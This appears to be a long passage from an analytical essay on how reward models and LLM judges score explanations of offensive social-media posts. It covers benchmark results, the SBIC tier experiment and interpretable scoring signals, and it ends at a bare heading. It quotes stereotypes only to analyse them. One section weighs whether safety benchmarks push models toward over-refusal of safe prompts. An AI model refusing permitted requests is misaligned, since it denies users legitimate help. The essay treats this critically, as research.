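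OffsetBias, which was trained on data designed to reduce evaluators' biases, was the only reward model to beat the shorter-answer rule, scoring 74%. This makes it more likely that length misled the others, but doesn't prove it.

Style can have a similar effect. *RewardAnything* (2025) cites an evaluation of nearly 40 reward models in which even state-of-the-art models reached only 46.6% accuracy when style interfered with the comparison. An explanation with headings and bullet points might therefore outscore a better one written as a plain paragraph.

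Christian and colleagues also found that more common words tended to score higher. For the prompt about the best thing ever, this happened in all ten models, partly because positive words are common in English. After the researchers controlled for this, the effect remained in only two models, but for the prompt about the worst thing ever, it remained in eight. A preference for common words would put dialect and slang at a disadvantage, and an explanation of an offensive post often has to quote slang. However, the experiment used single tokens, so it is only weak evidence of how the models would score whole texts in a dialect.

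A reward model's score can also depend on which model wrote the text. Malik and colleagues scored eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. A researcher who uses a Llama-based reward model to compare explanations by Llama and Qwen may therefore give Llama a small advantage. Checking the ranking with a reward model built on a different base would help detect this.

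### One score for people who disagree

A single-score reward model also has trouble when people want different things. Suppose that 60% of raters are moderators, who choose explanation A over explanation B 90% of the time. The other 40% are readers who don't want to see the stereotype repeated, and they choose B 90% of the time. Overall, A wins

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

or 58% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32. A model trained only on the moderators' choices would put A ahead by 2.2, and one trained only on the readers' choices would put B ahead by 2.2. The small difference of 0.32 looks like mild agreement that A is better, although hardly anyone holds that view. And if a system always shows the explanation with the higher score, the readers will nearly always get the one they like less.

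When an evaluator's choice differs from a real vote, it is rarely clear whether the evaluator made a mistake or people disagree about which response is better. The most accurate evaluator in Frick and colleagues' comparison, an ensemble of LLM judges, matched 68.6% of the Chatbot Arena votes. Some of the remaining 31.4% must be mistakes, but others may be cases where another voter would have agreed with the judges.

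Using two evaluators doesn't solve the problem either. In Gehrmann's test on summaries, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 89% of the cases, while human raters agreed on 73%. Two models can therefore agree about texts on which people would be divided. These models were prompted judges, though, so the result isn't evidence of how averaging preferences affects a reward model.

### What a high rank is worth

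RewardBench 2 contains 1,865 prompts. Most have one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the right answer highest, so guessing would give 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from real conversations with chat assistants that other benchmarks hadn't used. ArmoRM, which supplies the attribute scores for HARM, averages 66.5:

| Area | Prompts | What should score highest | ArmoRM |
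|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | an answer without factual errors | 65.7 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | an answer that obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 41.9 |
| Maths | 183 | the answer with the correct result | 66.1 |
| Safety | 450 | an answer that rightly declines all or part of a request | 82.2 |
| Focus | 495 | an answer that stays on topic | 76.6 |
| Ties | 102 | every correct answer, when there are several | 66.3 |

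The ties area is the closest match to a common problem with explanations, where one post can have several good ones. One prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the best and worst right answers. A model that does badly here may give very different scores to equally good explanations.

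Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in use. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers to questions from seven other tests, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. A model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with its average success at choosing answers. But none of the seven tests involved judging explanations, and the correlation was weaker for one test of instruction following and one of factual recall.

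The benchmark's scores were less predictive of training results. Reward models that shared a background with the language model they trained led to similarly good results across scores from 49.8 to 68.5. Some higher-scoring reward models built on a different base model did worse.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, combines the 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena with questions that have checkable answers. They tested its measures against the ratings of the nine copies of Llama trained with different reward models. The best measures had a correlation of about 0.77 with those ratings, while scores on the original RewardBench had a negative correlation. This shows that small differences near the top of the RewardBench ranking can be meaningless for a different job, though nine reward models, all near the top, are too few to establish that a high score is harmful.

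The two benchmarks can even reverse the order of two reward models:

| | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, average | 75.8 | 66.5 |
| Right answer chosen, in Frick and colleagues' pairs | 56% | 61% |
| Rating of the Llama copy trained with it | 1173 | 1189 |

Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's performance in its weaker categories predicted the ratings better than its average performance did. A developer choosing a scorer for explanations should therefore check how it does on its worst type of post, since a good average can hide poor performance there.

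### Do safety tests favour refusals?

Vecchi and colleagues argue that the safety sections of RewardBench and RewardBench 2 focus heavily on refusing harmful requests, and may unintentionally encourage reward models to be too cautious. Their description of RewardBench 2 is largely right. Each safety item has one answer that correctly declines and three that comply, so a model that always scored the declining answer highest would get full marks. The grading rules accept partial refusals where appropriate, though. Vecchi and colleagues also point out that Malik and colleagues left out some debatable categories, such as subjective questions.

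Frick and colleagues report that the safety pairs in the original RewardBench include both requests that a model should refuse and requests that it should answer. Vecchi and colleagues' claim that the preferred response is a refusal is therefore too broad for that benchmark. They name XSTest as one of its sources, and *RewardAnything* describes XSTest as a test for models that refuse safe prompts because they resemble dangerous ones. Refusing those prompts is wrong.

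Developers may select or tune reward models to do well on a benchmark, and only then can the benchmark make the models more cautious. A simpler objection to relying on these safety scores is that neither benchmark has a category for explaining why someone else's post is harmful, which is a different task from declining to help with a harmful request. ArmoRM's 82.2 on safety is therefore a poor guide to how it will score an explanation that names a stereotype.

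### When a general scorer is good enough

A general scorer still has advantages. It needs no new labels, so a team can use it from the first day of a project, and the same model can score summaries, translations and explanations. Gehrmann, who is sceptical of LLM judges, accepts that they could be useful where nobody has the data to train a dedicated metric. In his translation test, GPT-4o did better overall than the specialised metric, without the user training it for that task.

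General scorers also improve when they are built on better models. With the same combined preference data, Malik and colleagues' reward model scored 64.9 on RewardBench 2 when built on the base 8-billion-parameter Llama and 72.8 when built on Meta's instruction-tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version scored 76.1. This larger model raised the factuality score from 74.3 to 81.3 but lowered the focus score from 90.7 to 86.5.

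No single evaluator leads on every test in 2026. In the comparisons by Wu and colleagues and by Zhou and Li, single-score models such as Skywork-Reward-V2 did better on some benchmarks and reasoning judges did better on others. GPM scored highest on the easier version of Wang, Huo and colleagues' probing test. In the ranking published for RewardBench 2 in 2025, a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, came first with 77.2, and a reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, came second with 76.7. Newer judges have since replaced the ones in that ranking, so it is a poor guide to which judge to use now.

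A general scorer may be enough for comparing systems whose texts are similar in length and style. Before using one to choose between two explanations of the same post, it is safer to test it on pairs that people have ranked for that purpose. Even 200 pairs are useful. If the scorer gets 70% of them right, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which is small enough to show that it does better than guessing but too large to distinguish it from a scorer that gets 73%.

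## Testing a general reward model on explanations of offensive posts

Vecchi and colleagues needed far more explanations than people could rank by hand, so they generated ones whose ranking they could predict. They had language models explain each post three times, with more human notes in the prompt each time. Then they counted how often a scorer gave a higher score to the explanation written with more notes. The same design would work for graded essays or medical images, as long as experts have already written down what matters in each one.

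### Posts with notes on what they imply

The posts come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) published with *Social Bias Frames*. It contains 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate communities such as Stormfront. Nearly 14,000 are from three Reddit forums for offensive jokes. Three crowdworkers marked whether each post could offend anyone and, if so, whether it targeted a group. If it did, they named the group and wrote in a few words what the post implied about it, for example that women are less qualified.

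These implied statements make SBIC unusually useful, because the stereotype behind a joke often doesn't appear in its text. Vecchi and colleagues list ten earlier data sets for explaining hate speech, and seven of them mainly highlight the offensive words. Highlighting "black" in the computer joke wouldn't explain what is wrong with it.

However, the notes record how particular people read the posts. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a post was offensive 76% of the time, and on exactly which group it targeted 80% of the time. All the annotators were in the United States or Canada, and 82% were White and 4% were Black. For a joke about Black people, the note therefore usually records what White North Americans took it to imply. An explanation that matches the note has high fidelity to that reading, which may differ from how Black people would read the joke.

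### One post, three prompts

Vecchi and colleagues kept the offensive posts that had a note about a stereotype, and randomly dropped non-offensive posts until the two kinds were balanced. This left 30,899 posts. Four open models then explained each one: Falcon-3 (10 billion parameters), Phi-4 (14 billion), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Gemma-3 (27 billion). Every prompt contained the post and asked for a concise explanation of why it is or isn't offensive. The rest of the prompt depended on the tier:

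| Tier | Human notes in the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | whether people consider the post offensive |
| 3 | the same, plus the targeted group, its category and the stereotype |

Four models each explained all 30,899 posts at three tiers, producing a data set of 370,788 explanations called SBIC-Explain. The models always chose the most likely next token, so any difference between a model's three explanations of a post comes from the notes, not random sampling.

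Gemma's explanations of the computer joke changed with the notes in the prompt. In Tier 1, Gemma called the joke inoffensive and said that its writer misunderstands how computers work. In Tier 2, the prompt stated that the post was offensive but not why, and Gemma made up a reason, saying the joke could belittle people with technical knowledge. Only the Tier 3 explanation named the stereotypes about Black people. ArmoRM scored the three explanations 0.1025, 0.0795 and 0.0052, the reverse of the intended order.

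For offensive posts, the researchers assumed that Tier 3 is better than Tier 2, and Tier 2 better than Tier 1. For non-offensive posts, there is usually no stereotype to add, so the researchers treated Tiers 2 and 3 as equal and both as better than Tier 1. They therefore compared Tier 3 with Tier 2 only on offensive posts.

The tiers describe how explanations were produced, so a particular explanation can be worse than its tier suggests. The notes may be wrong, or the model may use them badly. The prompt also leaves out any doubt or disagreement among the annotators. SBIC averages their answers, and every post averaging at least 0.5 gets the same flat statement that people consider it offensive.

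The tiers may differ less if someone repeats the test with stronger models writing the explanations. A model that recognises the stereotype by itself will name it in the Tier 1 explanation, so the Tier 3 notes will add little.

### Checking the order with people

To check the assumed order, Vecchi and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 200 cases, each consisting of a post and one model's three explanations of it. The workers saw the explanations in random order without knowing their tiers. They rated each explanation's accuracy and then ranked all three from best to worst.

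The instructions defined the "best" explanation as one that accurately points out the offensive content, such as a stereotype or slur, and clearly explains why it is offensive. Vague explanations and those with unsupported details counted as worse. The instructions called this "faithful", but the definition concerns the post, so it describes explanatory fidelity. It also favours explanations that name a stereotype, and the Tier 3 prompt supplies one. The study therefore tests whether the extra notes produce explanations that meet the definition. It doesn't show that readers would choose those explanations without being told what to look for.

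Three workers ranked each case, giving 600 annotations. The researchers excluded workers who showed at least two signs of carelessness, such as finishing too quickly or ranking an explanation first after rating it inaccurate. This left 343 annotations from 26 workers, an average of fewer than two per case. The filters didn't depend on the tiers, so they shouldn't have favoured the expected result.

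The mean ranks were 2.18 for Tier 1, 1.99 for Tier 2 and 1.82 for Tier 3, where 1 is best and random ranking would give 2 for each. The order is as predicted, but the differences are small. The win rates, the shares of comparisons in which the higher tier won, show the same thing:

| Comparison | All posts | Offensive | Non-offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
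| Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Tier 3 over Tier 2 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Full order, 3 over 2 over 1 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The full order held in 23% of cases, against the 17% expected by chance, since three explanations can be ranked in six ways. On offensive posts, people didn't prefer Tier 2 to Tier 1. The computer joke suggests that this may be because a model that has the verdict but not the grounds for it can invent some, which makes its explanation no better than one with the wrong verdict.

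A Friedman test, which checks whether differences in mean rank could be due to chance, gave a p-value of about 0.00002. This is too low, because the reported test statistic matches a calculation with 343 independent rankings, but the rankings came from only 26 people and 200 cases. With 200 independent rankings and the same mean ranks, the p-value would be about 0.002, which is still small. The preference for higher tiers is therefore probably real, although repeated rankings by the same person could weaken the evidence further.

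Some of the noise may come from workers rushing. The researchers based the pay on an average of 1.5 minutes per task. The three explanations would take about 80 seconds to read at 238 words per minute, the speed the researchers used to catch careless workers. That leaves about ten seconds to read the post, rate each explanation and rank all three. A study with more time per task might find a stronger preference for Tier 3, or show that some of the apparent disagreement is genuine.

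### What the reward models preferred

Vecchi and colleagues then scored the explanations with ArmoRM and with URM, another general reward model with 8 billion parameters. They presented each explanation as an answer to a request to explain why the post is or isn't considered offensive. The models' input included the post but not the human notes, so they had to infer whether the joke relied on the stereotype.

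ArmoRM preferred Tier 2 to Tier 1 in 62% of pairs, Tier 3 to Tier 1 in 49%, and Tier 3 to Tier 2 in only 28%. URM's figures were 58%, 44% and 23%. The 49% and 44% look like guessing, but they combine opposite results for offensive and non-offensive posts:

| Comparison | People | ArmoRM | URM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive, Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Non-offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
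| Offensive, Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 2 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

On non-offensive posts, both reward models prefer the higher tier about as often as people do. On offensive posts, they also come close to people when neither explanation was written with a stereotype in the prompt. They differ sharply from people only when one explanation comes from Tier 3. This pattern is much better evidence of a specific problem than the overall figures are, because a reward model that was bad at judging explanations in general would probably do badly on non-offensive posts too.

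The human figures also change what counts as a good result. A scorer that matched every human ranking would prefer Tier 3 to Tier 2 on 59% of offensive posts. ArmoRM's 0.28 is about 31 points below that rate, compared with 72 points below a perfect score. If careless ranking pulled the human figure toward 50%, the real gap from human behaviour is larger. Either way, a scorer close to 1.00 would follow the tiers more strictly than people do.

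One weakness of the comparison is that people and reward models judged different sets of explanations. The reward models scored the whole test set, while people judged 200 cases that the researchers chose to be as varied as possible. Qwen wrote 36.7% of the explanations that people ranked and Phi wrote 16.0%, although each wrote a quarter of the full data set. A remedy is to have ArmoRM score the same 200 cases and count how often its scores match the human rankings. This would take only 600 scores and would test the reward model against people's choices instead of the tiers.

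### Why the judges' scores look so low

Vecchi and colleagues also used the four writing models as LLM judges. Each judge graded one explanation at a time from 1 to 5 and gave no reasons. Averaged over the judges, accuracy was 0.19 for Tier 2 over Tier 1, 0.18 for Tier 3 over Tier 1 and 0.11 for Tier 3 over Tier 2.

These figures count ties as errors, and a five-point scale produces many ties, so accuracy can look far worse than guessing even when a judge favors neither tier. For example, if 70% of pairs tie and the judge splits the rest evenly, its accuracy is 0.15. An accuracy of 0.11 could even come from a judge that ties on 89% of pairs and gets every other pair right. The researchers acknowledge the problem but don't report the number of ties, so we can't tell from the results whether the judges score vaguer explanations higher, as ArmoRM does.

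The solution is to report ties separately, as *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does in a small test of a judge that scores answers. People compared 96 pairs of conversations and marked 39 as equally good. In the other 57, their choice agreed with the judge's scores 41 times, or 72%. Counting the 39 ties as errors would have lowered the agreement to 43% and made the judge look worse than guessing.

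The average also hides differences between judges. On offensive posts, Falcon and Phi graded Tier 3 above Tier 2 in 15% and 14% of pairs, while Gemma and Qwen each did so in 7%. Gemma and Qwen may grade Tier 3 explanations lower, or they may give both explanations in a pair the same grade more often.

### Is offensive wording the cause?

ArmoRM and URM usually score Tier 3 explanations lower on offensive posts, but the tier results don't show why. Vecchi and colleagues argue that the models penalise sensitive language even when an explanation needs it, and they offer two further pieces of evidence for this.

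Three small classifiers trained on tweets rated how offensive, hateful and negative each text was. For Tier 3 explanations, ArmoRM's scores had a correlation of 0.45 with how inoffensive the wording was and −0.40 with how negative it was. URM's correlations were 0.37 and −0.43. The correlations with the hate classifier's ratings were much weaker, at 0.17 for ArmoRM and 0.13 for URM.

The trouble is that these correlations compare explanations of different posts. ArmoRM may give lower scores to anything written about a very offensive post, whatever words the explanation uses. The researchers' own figures suggest that it does:

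| Correlation of the Tier 3 score with inoffensive wording in | ArmoRM | URM |
|---|---|---|
| the Tier 3 explanation itself | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| the original post | 0.39 | 0.20 |

ArmoRM's scores correlate almost as strongly with the wording of the post as with the wording of the explanation. Its scores for Tier 1 explanations even correlate at 0.34 with inoffensive wording in the Tier 3 explanations, which are different texts. The evidence from URM is stronger, since its scores correlate more strongly with the explanation's wording than with the post's. URM's scores also correlate more strongly with negative sentiment in the explanation (−0.43) than in the post (−0.17).

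A better analysis would compare explanations of the same post, which would also avoid comparing scores across prompts. For each post, it would subtract the Tier 2 score from the Tier 3 score, and do the same with the two ratings of offensive wording. If the reward model penalises offensive wording, the score should fall most where the rating of offensive wording rises most.

### Toning down the explanations by hand

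The other piece of evidence is an experiment. The researchers rewrote Tier 3 explanations by hand to remove references to stereotypes and bias, and scored both versions with ArmoRM. The toned-down versions scored 37% higher on average. The paper prints four pairs:

| Subject of the post | Words, before and after | Score, before and after | Difference | Reported increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer painted black | 116, 43 | 0.0015, 0.0295 | 0.028 | 1,762% |
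| Ethiopian athlete | 54, 47 | 0.0781, 0.1215 | 0.043 | 56% |
| Buying stamps | 89, 45 | 0.0888, 0.1103 | 0.022 | 24% |
| Delivery robot | 57, 48 | 0.0659, 0.0878 | 0.022 | 33% |

The reported average increase of 37% is hard to interpret, since percentages of ArmoRM's score have no clear meaning. The mean of the four printed increases is 469%. Without the computer joke it is 37.7%, so the reported average may be based on only three explanations. The researchers don't report how many explanations they rewrote. A weaker but meaningful claim would be that ArmoRM preferred the toned-down version in all four printed pairs.

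It is also unclear which changes affected ArmoRM's scores, because the rewriting changed several things at once. All four new versions are shorter and more hedged. For example, "is considered offensive" becomes "may be considered offensive". The original explanation of the computer joke also repeats itself, calling the post offensive in its first and last sentences. ArmoRM could have scored the new version higher because it is tidier or more cautious, even if the stereotypes had no effect on the score.

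People did not compare the two versions either, so there is no evidence that the originals were better. At least two of the originals seem to misread their posts. In the post about stamps, a Hmong American customer asks for Pixar stamps, but the clerk pushes Chinese New Year stamps instead and says thank you in Chinese. According to the original explanation, the post spreads a stereotype about Asian people, but the customer is complaining about being stereotyped. The toned-down version describes the post as a personal encounter involving cultural assumptions, which is vaguer but more accurate.

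The other post jokes that an email about a fast-food delivery robot was more believable than the Trump presidency. The original explanation reverses the comparison and claims that the joke calls conservatives gullible. A low score for this explanation might therefore be correct.

### Other possible causes

Length is unlikely to explain the results. Across the four writing models, Tier 2 explanations average 103 words and Tier 3 explanations 100, a difference too small to account for ArmoRM's 28%. Gemma's Tier 3 explanations are longer than its Tier 2 ones (136 words against 123), yet on offensive posts ArmoRM agreed with the tiers least often for Gemma's explanations. Tier 1 explanations are longer than Tier 3 ones, averaging 119 words, which might have helped them win some pairs against Tier 3.

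Group names are a more serious rival explanation, given the low scores that Christian and colleagues found for references to some minority groups. The Tier 3 prompt supplies the group's name as well as the stereotype, so ArmoRM might give lower scores to any text containing the words "Black people". One printed example, about a pastor joke, doesn't fit this hypothesis well. ArmoRM scored its Tier 3 explanation 0.0427 and its Tier 2 explanation 0.1328, even though the targeted group was Christian clergy. However, the Tier 3 explanation mentions sexual abuse, which may have lowered the score by itself.

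Reward models may also avoid stereotypes at the expense of relevance. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that the models that avoid stereotypes most strongly score even irrelevant responses above coherent ones containing a stereotype. For the computer joke, ArmoRM similarly scored an explanation about technical knowledge above one about race. But leading reward models favour stereotypes about gender, so the penalty for Tier 3 might be smaller or absent for jokes about women. Vecchi and colleagues break down their results by offensiveness and by writing model but not by targeted group, so they can't show whether this happens.

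Separating these causes requires explanations that differ in one respect at a time. Here are four invented explanations of the computer joke:

| | Names the stereotype | Doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | The joke relies on the beliefs that Black people are fast and do not work. | The joke relies on some beliefs about a group of people and how they behave. |
| Hedged | The joke may rely on the beliefs that Black people are fast and do not work. | The joke may rely on some beliefs about a group of people and how they behave. |

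The two texts in each row have the same number of words. If ArmoRM rewards hedging, both hedged versions should score higher than the firm ones above them. If it penalises the stereotype, both texts on the left should score lower than those on the right. Replacing "Black people" with "some people" on the left would then show how much of the penalty comes from the group's name. Running this test on a hundred posts targeting several groups would be more informative than the hand-rewritten explanations and would need only a few hundred scores.

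### Would newer evaluators do better?

The evaluators in this test have 8 to 27 billion parameters and date from 2024 and 2025. Reward models and judges have since become much better at comparing chat answers, so the results don't show how well the best evaluators of 2026 would do on the same explanations.

A newer reward model may still have this problem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* found that a model's rank on standard benchmarks predicted its accuracy on social questions, but not its bias about gender or occupation. Stronger safety training could also worsen the results on Tier 3 if it makes a model avoid stereotypes more strongly.

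*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared how people and language models rated explanations of why a system recommended something, and found that larger models tended to agree more closely with people. Both people and models gave higher ratings to longer explanations, with correlations of 0.46 for people and 0.51 for models. But explanations of recommendations rarely repeat anything offensive, so a judge that does well on this task could still avoid naming a stereotype.

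*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested larger judges on language models' explanations of their own answers. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B agreed closely on how trustworthy the explanations were, with a correlation of 0.86. Gemma-3-27B, also one of the four judges in the tier test, agreed with neither, so its results may be a poor guide to those of larger judges.

None of the three judges' ratings correlated with people's ratings to a statistically significant degree. The highest correlation was 0.50, for GPT-OSS-120B on coherence (p = 0.10). These figures imply only about 12 data points, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. Still, the close agreement between two judges doesn't prove that either agrees with people. The same caution applies to *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), which compares prompts, rating scales and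 models for judging text. The paper acknowledges that the correct answers in one task were partly decided by agreement between judges, which weakens its findings on accuracy.

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) describes the evidence on using LLMs to judge replies to hate speech as mixed. In one earlier study, a judge that compared replies in pairs ranked the systems that wrote them much as people did, but this doesn't show that it could judge a single reply. Most of the earlier studies also report correlation with human ratings instead of agreement. A judge that rated every reply one point higher than people did would correlate perfectly with them without ever giving the same rating.

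*HateXScore* (2026) uses four separate checks instead of one overall judgement. They test whether an explanation of hate speech states a clear conclusion, quotes the words that support it, identifies the protected group and is logically consistent. The paper reports strong agreement with human evaluation. Because HateXScore gives credit for identifying the group, it should be less likely than ArmoRM to favour an explanation that leaves the group out. None of the four checks covers the stereotype itself, so an explanation could identify the right group and still give the wrong reason.

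No test of a leading 2026 judge on the three tiers appears to be public, but running one would take few resources. It should use human-ranked Tier 2 and Tier 3 explanations of offensive posts, because the reward models differed most from people when comparing these tiers. The judge should compare the two explanations in each pair directly, once in each order, because judges can favour a text for its position. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as undecided. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about five percentage points, small enough to distinguish a judge that prefers Tier 3 about as often as people do from one that behaves like ArmoRM.

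## Choosing interpretable signals

When a general reward model ranks explanations badly, a researcher doesn't have to train a new one from scratch. Another option is to measure several properties of each explanation and combine them into a new score:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is an interpretable signal, a measured property whose meaning someone can name, such as length, toxicity or coherence. Each w is a weight that sets how much its signal counts. Signals can come from a multi-attribute reward model, a simple calculation on the text, a language model's answers to fixed questions, or features inside a reward model. These sources differ in the resources they require and in how far a researcher can trust a signal's name.

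### ArmoRM's 19 attributes

ArmoRM's combined score tends to be low for explanations that name a stereotype, but the attribute scores behind it may still be useful. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained the model to predict 19 kinds of rating from existing data sets:

| Source of the ratings | Examples | Attributes |
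|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | complexity, style, explanation, instruction following and readability of code |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | a single score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
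| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | a language model's rating |

ArmoRM starts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model already trained on preference pairs and leaves it unchanged. For each text, this model produces a long list of numbers at the last token, and ArmoRM predicts each attribute as a weighted sum of those numbers. All 19 scores therefore come from the same internal representation. Fitting the weights took only linear regression on a CPU. Adding a twentieth attribute, such as whether an explanation names the right group, would take just as little computation, but someone would first have to rate enough explanations for it.

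To combine the attributes, a small network called a gate sets 19 weights based on the prompt. The weights can't be negative, and they add up to 1. Here is an invented example with two attributes:

| | Specific explanation | Vague explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Combined, with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Combined, with weights 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

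The attribute scores stay the same, but the change in weights reverses the order. Wang and colleagues designed the gate so that safety would count heavily for prompts that could easily lead to unsafe answers and count little for maths problems. A request to explain a racist joke may resemble a dangerous prompt, so safety might count most in the cases where a good explanation has to repeat a stereotype. This is only a possible cause of ArmoRM's low scores, but it is easy to check. Two explanations of the same post have the same prompt and therefore the same weights, so a researcher can list how much each attribute contributed to the difference between their scores.

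Before applying the weights, ArmoRM corrects for length. Most attributes correlated strongly with verbosity, and the gate couldn't offset this because it has no negative weights. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute, with the multiple set to bring the correlation to zero on UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback's texts are chat answers, so the correction may be too strong or too weak for explanations of about 100 words.

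ArmoRM's scores also have an unusually small scale. According to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, ArmoRM's scores for two texts typically differ by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 4 to 10 for a Skywork reward model. These small differences may still reflect strong preferences. When training the gate, Wang and colleagues multiplied the scores by a factor that started at 100 before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. With a factor of 100, the gap of 0.028 between the two explanations of the computer joke would imply a 94% preference for the vague one. This figure is only a rough guide, because the factor changed during training and the paper doesn't give its final value.

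ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the single-score model it was built on scored 83.6. Its biggest improvement was on difficult chat comparisons, from 65.1 to 76.8. But the gate was trained on about a million preference pairs, and the paper doesn't test a single-score model trained further on the same pairs. The named attributes may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

The attribute names need checking. The "truthfulness" score predicts the rating GPT-4 would give a chat answer, because GPT-4 rated the UltraFeedback examples. HelpSteer's "correctness" score predicts ratings by 200 people in the United States. The researchers kept these similar attributes separate because the raters followed different rules. Neither score necessarily measures whether an explanation identifies the right stereotype. The direct test is to have people rate a few hundred explanations for the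 named property and check whether their ratings match the attribute scores, preferably by comparing explanations of the same post.

### Features computed from the text

Some signals don't need a reward model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) adds four features to ordinary text-based scorers: the length of a reply, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt. Length takes almost no computation, and small existing models supply the toxicity and similarity scores.

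They tested the features on HH-RLHF, a set of conversations with a chat assistant in which people chose between two final replies. It has 160,800 pairs for training and 8,550 for testing. The scoring formula is

r(x, y) = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, h is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text, and f contains the four features. The first term scores the text alone. The second adds a fixed amount for each unit of a feature, so a negative weight on toxicity would lower the score of every toxic reply. The third multiplies features by parts of the text representation, which allows the effect of toxicity to depend on what the reply is about.

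The third term makes the scorer more flexible but harder to interpret. If the scorer used only the first two terms, a researcher could look up the weight on toxicity and know its direct effect. Once the third is added, toxicity might lower the score of one reply and raise the score of another, so no single weight describes its effect.

All ten scorers improved, by 7 to 11 percentage points of pairwise accuracy. The best was a DeBERTa reward model, which rose from 0.72 to 0.83. Oprea and Bâra also added the features to it one at a time:

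| Features added | Pairwise accuracy | Gain over text alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | – |
| Refusal | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Length | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Similarity | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Toxicity | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| All four | 0.83 | 0.11 |

These gains are surprisingly large given how little the features differ between chosen and rejected replies. Chosen replies average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The refusal rate is 72% to 73% for both, and the similarity scores are nearly identical. Toxicity is close to zero for most replies, although more of the rejected ones score high.

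Oprea and Bâra suggest that features with little effect on their own become useful in combination, which is possible in principle. Suppose people prefer a refusal when the request is dangerous and an answer when it is harmless. If the two kinds of request are equally common, chosen and rejected replies will have the same refusal rate, but refusal will predict every choice once the scorer accounts for the request. The third term of the formula could learn this rule.

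However, the ablation doesn't show that the features strengthen one another. Their separate gains add up to 16 points, but using them together gains only 11, as one would expect if they partly overlapped. The formula also has no term that multiplies one feature by another, so any interaction would have to be between a feature and the text.

The comparison of averages may be misleading. The final replies printed in the paper are all shorter than 500 characters, so an average length of about 950 characters probably includes the earlier conversation. A refusal rate above 70% also makes more sense for whole conversations than for single replies. Both versions of a conversation share the earlier part, so including it would make them look more alike than the replies are. The features may therefore be stronger than the paper's analysis suggests.

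Even so, the scorer computes all four features from text that the language model already receives. The features can make information easier to use, or restore some that the model loses when it shortens a long conversation, but they add no new information about the reply. An 11-point gain from such features would be remarkable, and the paper reports no repeated training runs or confidence intervals. If the test used all 8,550 pairs, the margin of error from the choice of pairs is only about one point, which is too small to explain the gain. A difference in how the two versions were trained could explain it.

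The description of the evaluation is also incomplete. The paper defines its F1 score by whether the chosen reply scores higher, so the correct answer is always "yes". Under that definition, an accuracy of 0.83 implies an F1 of 0.91, but the paper reports 0.82, so the researchers must have calculated it another way.

A simple control would give each reply the four features of a randomly selected reply instead of its own, with everything else unchanged. If accuracy still rose, the features' content couldn't be the reason. The study is a good reason to try features that take little compute, but it is a poor basis for expecting an 11-point gain until someone runs this test with several random seeds.

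The same features would probably be less useful for explanations of offensive posts. Few explanations are refusals, so the refusal feature would hardly vary. Similarity to the prompt could reward an explanation for repeating the post. Toxicity is the most troublesome feature because a classifier may give high scores to both a hateful text and an accurate explanation of why it is hateful. Giving toxicity a positive weight wouldn't solve this, because it would reward gratuitous slurs.

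### Concepts and rubric questions

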